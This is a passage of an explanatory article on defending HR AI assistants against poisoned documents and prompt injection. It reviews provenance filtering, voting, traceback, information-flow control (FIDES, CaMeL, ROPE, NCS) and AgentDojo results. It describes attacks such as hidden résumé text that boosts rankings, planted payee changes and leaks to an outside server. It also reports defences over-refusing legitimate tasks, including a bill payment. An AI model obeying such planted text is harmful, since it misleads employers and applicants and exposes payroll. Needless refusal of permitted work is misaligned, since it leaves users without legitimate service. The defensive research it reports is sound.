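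Copies that people have pasted into other files are harder to find. Comparing hashes finds exact copies but misses reworded ones. Keeping files that contain pasted copies out of the approved store at least prevents the assistant from using them for policy answers. If the ledger allows no deletions, the company can still remove a file by deleting its text from the index and keeping its hash and dates in the ledger.

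### A test of filtering by source

The test closest to an HR handbook used building regulations, which also contain exact figures and go through official revisions. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) built an assistant on official UK documents and created 150 questions to test it. In the main test of defences, the thesis planted up to five false passages for each of 72 questions and none for the other 78. The assistant answered each question three times.

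One defence compared every passage with a list of official files and their hashes. Official passages received a trust score of 2 and unlisted ones −1, which pushed the planted passages out of the results. Another defence used a second model to check each sentence of the answer against its cited source, and withheld the answer unless the source supported it. In the table, a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

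| Defence | Attack success | Correct, attacked questions | Refused, attacked questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% | 89.7% |
| List of official files | 2.3% | 85.7% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Checking the answer's citations | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 19.4% | 76.9% | 32.1% |

The official list was clearly the better defence. The combination with no successful attacks was almost useless because it refused most questions. An employer comparing products should therefore ask for the refusal rate alongside the attack success rate. The list's good result also depended on its settings. One change to how the filter compared search results reduced accuracy on a clean index by 32 percentage points.

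The filter kept every planted passage out of the prompt, but five of 216 answers gave the attacker's figure. He's system also had a model write short descriptions of the things mentioned in the documents, and these descriptions had no source attached. For two of the affected questions, He captured the full prompt and found the false claim in the descriptions. Filtering at search time was too late because the planted files had already affected the index. He recommends approving documents before indexing them.

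The same gap hid a drawback of the filter, which also blocks genuine documents missing from the official list. He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the index but left it off the list. The filter withheld its passages, but the system still answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on it, because the amendment's wording was getting through in the descriptions. The system answered 16 when the amendment was on the list and three when it wasn't in the index at all. If the company closed the gap, the assistant would probably miss a new policy until HR registered it.

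He also planted three fake amendment notices, apparently without the filter on. All 18 answers included the false figure and the claim that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original rule. Many also included the correct figure, but attributed it to the old edition. A fake notice of new pay dates could mislead Ana in the same way.

These results come from one system and one answering model, and the attacker did not forge entries on the official list for the planted files. They still make a good case for excluding unapproved files outright instead of using their source as one factor in a score. Mohanty and colleagues tested the scoring approach with a system that screens documents, ranks the results partly by source, and takes a vote among three models. It cut the success rate of a known attack from 79% to 1%. When the attacker changed only the formatting of the planted documents, the attack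 succeeded 62% of the time with the system in place and 56% of the time without any defence.

### Answering from each passage separately

Instead of judging sources, RobustRAG (2024) limits how much any single passage can affect the answer. The model answers the question from each passage on its own, and the software then combines the answers. In the simplest version, the most common answer wins. If m of k passages are false and every genuine passage leads to the right answer, the vote comes out right when

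k − m > m

With five passages, two false ones lose by three votes to two.

This needs at least one model run per passage. It also needs several genuine passages on the same point, which a company handbook may not have. Patil (2026) makes this objection about government documents in *RAGShield*. If the handbook page and the staff note are the only passages that mention pay dates, the vote is tied at one to one.

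Asking several models to read the same passages together is a poor substitute. When almost everything retrieved was false, the three models in Mohanty and colleagues' tests agreed 96% of the time, while the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. Even when most passages were genuine, attacks on their full system succeeded 13% of the time with one false passage in five and 42% of the time with two. They consider RobustRAG's separate answers a sounder design than their own vote.

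According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), later methods such as Reliability-Aware RAG and ReliabilityRAG (both 2025) also estimate how trustworthy each source is. A company could take those estimates from its provenance records, but for Ana's question, leaving the note out would be simpler.

Software can instead discard passages whose content looks suspicious, but this can reduce accuracy when the model depends on the documents. In *CamoDocs* (2026), a defence called TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents in a test with no attack, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. The questions were about fictional events, so the model could not have learned the answers in training, and the same is true of questions about company policies.

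### Tracing a wrong answer

If the assistant does tell Ana that pay day is the 31st, HR needs to find the text responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts from the question and the wrong answer. It retrieves the most relevant passages, identifies those that caused the error, sets them aside and searches again until the top results contain no more planted text. Checking the whole knowledge base would take much longer and wrongly flag more harmless passages.

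RAGCharacter, described in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), tries to find the exact characters in a chunk that are responsible for a bad answer. This would help if someone had altered one line of a long benefits guide. The method needs a log of the question, the answer and the retrieved chunks. The provenance record then shows which account uploaded the file, though that account may have been stolen.

None of this starts until someone notices the error, and the assistant's tone doesn't help them notice it. In tests by He, planted text lowered accuracy on the questions the system answered by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers that used firm language such as "must" fell by only 4.3 points.

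### Approved documents that are wrong

A thief with Ben's account may be able to change the pay date and sign the new version with Ben's key. Patil points out that checking signatures alone gives no protection in this case. Comparing the new page's vector with the old one doesn't help either. A passage whose tax deduction was changed from $15,000 to $65,000 still had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the original.

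Requiring a second approver limits what a thief can do with one stolen account. In the design by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, one key is enough to add a passage, but changing or deleting an existing one needs signatures from several editors. Together with the design's other checks, this rule blocked all 12 attacks they tried on the update process, but none of those attacks added a false passage with a valid signature. A thief with one stolen key could therefore still add a page headed "Updated pay dates". HR should require two approvals for additions as well.

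Patil's RAGShield extracts the figures from each document, compares them with other sources, and flags changes outside the usual update dates. It caught all 430 altered figures in a test based on US tax publications, while defences that compare vectors missed 79% to 90%. The test favoured RAGShield because the attacks and the reference figures came from the same publications. An employer could do something similar by comparing the handbook's pay dates with the payroll calendar, provided no single account can edit both.

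Hidden text is a problem even when the approver is honest. If the head of HR looks only at the visible page, her signature also covers the hidden words, and the hash will confirm only that the file, including those words, hasn't changed. The NSA and its partners warn that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect how a machine processes the data. She should approve the extracted text as well as the visible page, and the system should index only what she approved.

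Automatic checks cannot reliably replace a careful approver. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried a model that looks for contradictions between new passages and existing ones. It scored 0.18 at separating silent changes of fact from honest updates, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to treat a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. A method that looked for near-copies scored 0.998, but completely rewording the passage defeated it.

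A benefits guide can be authentic and still wrong. Suppose the insurer signs its 2027 guide but prints last year's deductible by mistake. The signature and hash would still be valid, so HR has to check the main figures against the contract before approving the guide. An expiry date limits how long a missed error can last, and showing Ana the guide's year and source gives her a chance to question it.

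### Résumés

HR can record when a résumé arrived, which account sent it and what its hash was. The hash lets HR check later whether anyone changed the file after the applicant submitted it, which could matter if the applicant disputes a rejection. These records don't make the contents any safer, because any instructions the applicant hid in the file were there before HR computed the hash.

Keeping the résumé in the store for outside uploads stops the assistant from using it to answer Ana's questions about pay or leave. But Ben still has to read it, even though nobody has approved it. The record of its origin then helps only if software uses that record to restrict what the assistant may do next.

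## 2025 to 2026: restricting what the assistant may do after reading an untrusted file

Ben needs his assistant to read Carl's résumé, but not to contact Carl's server afterwards. Information-flow control can enforce that limit. It labels each piece of text with how far the company trusts its source and who may read the text, and software outside the model checks the labels before each action. The check doesn't have to recognise planted text, so rewording that text doesn't help an attacker. However, it also blocks some legitimate tasks, and it can't stop a résumé from swaying the assistant's summary.

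### Labels and the check

The idea is older than language models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on it from 1976. A label has two parts, an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a list of permitted readers. When a model writes something after reading several texts, the software can't tell which of them influenced it. It therefore gives the new text the lowest integrity of any of them, and only the readers they all have in common:

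(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (the lower of i₁ and i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The intersection of readers is the same as in participant-aware access control, but the integrity label is new. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to compare Carl's expected salary with the pay bands.

| Text | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Pay-band sheet | Trusted | HR |
| Carl's résumé | Untrusted | HR |
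| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Untrusted | HR |

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out two checks. A consequential action, such as sending an email, may go ahead only if its label is trusted. Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is a permitted reader. If a proposed action has the label (i, R), and V is the set of people who would see the data, the software allows it when

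(the action is inconsequential or i = trusted) and V ⊆ R

| Action proposed after reading the résumé | Who would see the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Show Ben a private summary | Ben | Allow, because it is inconsequential and Ben is in HR |
| Open a web address on Carl's server | Carl | Refuse, because both checks fail |
| Email the summary to the head of HR | Head of HR | Refuse, because the integrity check fails |

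The first decision depends on the chat window not loading outside images. If the window does load them, the software has to treat displaying the summary as an external request.

The two checks prevent different problems. With only the reader check, planted text could still make the assistant send a misleading email to someone in HR. The assistant could also send salaries to an outsider if it had only the integrity check and Ben's own request led it to do so, though Costa and colleagues would treat that disclosure as intentional.

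The third decision is a nuisance if Ben asked for that email. To allow the email safely, the system has to choose its actions without letting the résumé's text influence the choice.

### Planning without reading the file

In 2023 Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a named variable, and the privileged model can pass that variable to a tool without reading its contents.

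Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) takes this further by having the privileged model write a short program before anything opens the file. For a request to record Carl's experience, the program might be:

```
resume = read_file("Carl")
years  = quarantined_model("Years of relevant experience?", resume)
update_record("Carl", "experience", years)
```

The software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks those origins before sensitive steps. Text in the résumé can't add a fourth line or change whose record the third line updates, but it can still make the second line return 20 years instead of two. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can change what the email says but not who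 receives it.

A program written in advance is a handicap when the next step depends on what a file contains. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a set of tasks that often require an assistant to change its plan along the way. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models. No attack succeeded either, but that is little evidence of a useful defense when the assistant completes no tasks. Ma and colleagues designed a competing system, so an independent test would be more convincing.

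Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to summarize Carl's résumé and email the summary to the head of HR.

1. The planning model requests the résumé.
2. The software sees that the résumé is less trusted than the conversation so far. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
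3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable, which is also untrusted.
4. The planning model requests an email to the head of HR with the second variable as its body.
5. The software checks the request. The choice of tool and recipient came from Ben's trusted request, and the head of HR may read the data. If the policy accepts untrusted text in the body, the email goes out.

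FIDES hides only the parts of a result that would lower the conversation's label. For example, the planning model might still receive an email's arrival time, but not its subject or body.

Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the file before it can choose the next step. It can open the variable, which makes the whole conversation untrusted, or it can ask the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence an action because one bit is too small to hold a planted command. For example, if Ben wants to invite Carl only when Carl has a driving licence, text in the résumé could turn a no into a yes, but it couldn't make the assistant do anything except issue the invitation.

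The guarantee covers data that the assistant sends directly, but not what an outsider can infer from its actions. If Ben tells the assistant to invite Carl only if his expected salary fits the pay band, Carl can infer something about the band from the invitation. Costa and colleagues accept this gap. To close it, the system would have to refuse nearly every action that outsiders can see after reading confidential data.

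### AgentDojo

Most of these systems report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments, which cover office work, Slack, travel and banking. They wrote 97 tasks for users and 27 goals for attackers, then paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases

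In each case, the planted text sits somewhere an outsider could write, such as an email or a file. Ordinary code then checks the environment to see whether the assistant did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. A language model would be a poor judge because the planted text might influence it too. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

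The benchmark measures the share of tasks the assistant completes with and without an attack, and the attack success rate. In 2024 no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. The office environment, with its email, calendar and cloud drive, is the closest to HR work.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. An ordinary planner carried out 152 planted attacks, while FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases the team thought the benchmark had misjudged, including attacks that changed only the wording of a text, so they don't show whether FIDES prevents an attack that slants a summary.

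The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES beats the ordinary planner by 8 points when both have checks. An employer would care more about the 34 points lost compared with having no checks. Some of that loss comes from GPT-4o confusing variables or making unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

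The checks caused other failures by design. Many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. An HR assistant would fail in the same way if Ana asked it to enrol her in a health plan by following the insurer's guide, unless HR had approved the guide and the software labelled it trusted.

### Simpler designs for hiring and benefits

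An employer can get some of this protection without tracking labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from several companies and universities, describe six designs based on the principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. The HR examples below are illustrations, except for résumé ranking, which comes from their paper.

| Design | HR example | What planted text can still do |
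|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Ana asks for her leave balance, and the assistant opens the right page | Nothing, if it is in a file |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes the steps before it reads any file | Ben asks for a résumé summary to go to the head of HR | Change the summary |
| Map-reduce: a separate model call reads each file and returns a fixed kind of answer | The assistant ranks 300 résumés | Change the answer for its own file |
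| Dual model: a planner and a quarantined reader | The assistant fills in a comparison of two candidates | Supply false values |
| Code, then execute: the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The assistant updates several applicant records | Supply false values |
| Context minimisation: the software drops the user's wording once it has served its purpose | Ana pastes part of an email into a benefits question | Influence the search, but not the writing of the answer |

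In their résumé example, if one model reads all 300 résumés together, Carl can plant text in his that praises him or tells the model to reject people who worked at a certain company. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each résumé and returns only items such as years of experience or a score. Ordinary software then sorts the results. Carl can still move himself up, but he can't change the other 299 applicants' results or their order relative to one another.

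Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that a particularly good-looking résumé could give a candidate the same boost as a hidden command. That's less reassuring when the model returns only a score, because a hidden command can raise the score without making any claim that Ben could check. Years of experience and degrees are better outputs, since he can compare them with the résumé.

Summaries are harder to protect than rankings. In the proposed solution, a privileged model writes a template from the job advert, such as "candidate X has Y more years of experience than the others". Quarantined models extract the years from each résumé, and a program does the subtraction. This keeps planted praise out of the summary, although a false number can still get in.

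The paper's design for medication leaflets would also work well for benefits questions. The model only finds the relevant passages, and the software displays them word for word. Ana would then see the guide's own sentence about her deductible, though the model could still miss an exception on another page.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, an assistant should have no more than two of these abilities in a single session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing data or communicating externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers changes to records.

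| Task | Untrusted input | Private data | Changes or outside messages | Within the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Ana's health plan, using HR-approved guides | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare résumés with the pay bands and show Ben the result | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read résumés and send interview invitations, with no private data in reach | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compare résumés with the pay bands and email the candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless a person supervises |

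The third task follows the rule, but planted text could still get Carl an interview. Restricting the assistant to two abilities mainly limits the damage an attack can do.

### Letting the request decide which sources count

Fixed labels work badly when a user legitimately wants a value from an outside source. Suppose Ana emails new bank details from her work account, and Ben asks the assistant to update her record from that email. The assistant couldn't make the change if it distrusted all email, but trusting all email would expose payroll to fraud. ROPE, the system from Ma and colleagues, uses the wording of the request to decide which sources to accept.

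Before anyone uses the assistant, the developer lists every tool that can change something and every input that could do harm, such as a payee or a web address. Each of these inputs gets a default rule about where its value may come from. ROPE then works in three steps:

1. A model called the router reads only Ben's request and trusted account information. It notes that Ben named Ana as a source and adjusts the rules for this task.
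2. As the assistant works, ordinary software records the origin of each text, using evidence such as a verified sender address. A claim in the text itself doesn't count.
3. Before the assistant changes the record, a program checks that the account number appears in full in an accepted source.

The number from Ana's real email passes, but one from a stranger's email signed "Ana" fails, however persuasive the wording. A thief using Ana's own email account would get through, so the company would still need its usual checks on payroll changes.

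Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach an input protected in this way. They assume that the origin records are accurate, protected records stay clean, and the developer's list is complete. The table gives their AgentDyn results for GPT-4o-mini, with 560 attack cases.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
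| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT, which infers a plan from the request | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| Progent, which writes a policy for tool calls | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

They also ran attacks that adapted to each defence over six rounds. These attacks had almost no effect on ROPE, but they raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% on the model Qwen3-235B. Six rounds is modest compared with the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, but the proof gives a better reason for confidence than the test does. The comparison didn't include FIDES.

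ROPE depends on a good router. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. With Gemini 3 Flash instead, the attack success rate rose to 5.8% because that model relaxed too many rules. Forbidding the router to relax any default rule reduced the rate to zero for every router tested, but the assistant then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the cheaper routers.

Across both benchmarks and all models, 51 of the standard attacks got past ROPE. In 23, the assistant's reply to the user recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In 21, the assistant sent harmful content through a permitted channel, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive choice depend on text that the attacker could write.

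ROPE also refused legitimate requests. In one task, a user asked the assistant to pay an electricity bill, but the account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because it couldn't distinguish a genuine number from a planted one. An HR officer would have the same problem with a benefits invoice unless the insurer's account number was already in a protected record.

### Signing the steps in advance

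Payroll follows nearly the same steps every month, so a company can authorise them beforehand. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, propose a system called Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS). A member of staff writes a list of steps that names the tool for each one and limits the values it may use. Software links the steps by hashes, starting from the last:

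Bᵢ = Tᵢ ‖ H(Bᵢ₊₁)

Here Tᵢ is the instruction for step i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Each block therefore contains the hash of the next one. The staff member signs only the hash of the first block and the number of blocks. Changing, removing or reordering any later step breaks the chain.

When the assistant runs, NCS checks the signature, verifies one block at a time, and releases that block's instruction. The model proposes a tool call, and a program compares it with the instruction. If planted text in a timesheet causes the model to propose paying a different account, the call fails the comparison. The comparison can ignore order where order doesn't matter, but for a batch of payments it can still count duplicates, so two identical payments to one person count as two.

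Weng and colleagues first tested NCS on AgentDojo.

| Model | Completed without an attack, no defence | Completed without an attack, NCS | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, NCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 83.3% | 75.0% | 69.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 58.3% | 58.3% | 69.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 69.4% | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |

The remaining 8.3% came entirely from an attack that only had to get a hotel's name into the answer. All percentages in this table are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each is based on about 36 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

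A second test, closer to payroll fraud, used 85 cases in which the assistant was supposed to use a financial tool and planted text was meant to change the payee or the amount. Without a defence, the attack worked every time on GPT-4o-mini and 51.8% of the time on DeepSeek-Chat. With NCS, it never worked. In 30 workplace tasks from another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, planted files misled the undefended assistant in six tasks and the protected one in none. Without an attack, the undefended assistant fully completed five tasks and the protected one completed four.

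Weng and colleagues also tested FIDES and got much worse results than Microsoft. Attacks succeeded 19.4% of the time on DeepSeek-Chat, 27.8% on GPT-5-Chat and 50.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Different labels or policies could explain this, since attacks also succeeded in Microsoft's tests when FIDES's checks were off. An employer setting up FIDES could also choose labels or policies that let attacks through.

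NCS suits a monthly pay run better than Ben's questions about applicants, because someone must know the steps well enough to sign them. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended assistants for that reason. NCS would also enforce a wrong deduction if someone had signed it.

### Blocked tasks and the work of labelling

Critics can fairly say that an assistant that completes half of its tasks isn't very useful. The designers give different answers. Costa and colleagues expect better models to recover much of the loss, and their o1 results support this. Ma and colleagues blame rules that treat every request alike. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't expect today's models to make a general-purpose assistant reliably safe, so they recommend narrower assistants.

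The last answer fits HR fairly well. Ben mostly wants the assistant to read, compare and summarise résumés, which doesn't require it to send anything. A hiring assistant could lose less usefulness from these checks than the benchmark assistants did, though none of these papers tested a hiring assistant.

Labelling is a bigger practical obstacle. AgentDojo had no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. An employer won't know in advance where planted text will be. It can base labels for permitted readers on its access-control lists and integrity labels on its document approvals, but one wrong label can undo the protection. If someone marks the staff note as trusted, any employee can write text that the checks will accept.

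The assistant's software must also carry each label from the source system to the check. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that platforms record origins unevenly. The results for FIDES, ROPE and NCS come from research systems in simulated environments, so an employer buying a commercial assistant should ask the vendor which actions it checks and where the labels come from.

### When the software asks Ben

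Instead of refusing an action, a system can ask the user to approve it. This lets many otherwise blocked tasks go ahead, but it relies on the user's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests they find annoying. Even a careful person can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

If the assistant asked Ben to approve three actions for each of 300 applicants, he would see 900 requests. If it asked only when an action failed a check, he might see a handful and have time to read them. The FIDES and ROPE papers present their checks as a way to decide most cases without asking anyone.

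Ordinary software should show Ben the recipient and the exact data in the approval request, because planted text could control a description written by the model. With those details, he can easily judge a request to send a pay band to an unfamiliar address, which he couldn't do if asked only "Allow the assistant to continue?" The action must also wait for his answer, which it didn't in the Notion case.

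### A biased summary that breaks no rule

Suppose hidden text in Carl's résumé leads the model to describe him in a summary as the strongest candidate. The software correctly allows the summary because it goes only to Ben, who has permission to read everything in it. Ben himself then invites Carl, and no label tracks the summary's influence on his decision.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can still manipulate a quarantined model, for instance into returning an empty summary. They suggest that a stricter policy could require every input to an action to be trusted, but in hiring that would rule out using anything from a résumé. Ma and colleagues say that ROPE does not cover harm from misleading replies.

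An "untrusted" label beside the summary wouldn't help Ben tell Carl's from an honest applicant's, because every résumé summary would carry the same label. Showing him the sentence in the résumé that supports each claim would be more useful. If the only support for "strongest candidate" is a line he can't find on the visible page, he has good reason to open the file and look for hidden text.

This gap matters because most of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés made claims rather than giving commands, so it could work without the assistant sending data anywhere. The checks in this section would protect the pay-band sheet from Carl, but they wouldn't stop a hidden list of skills from improving his ranking.
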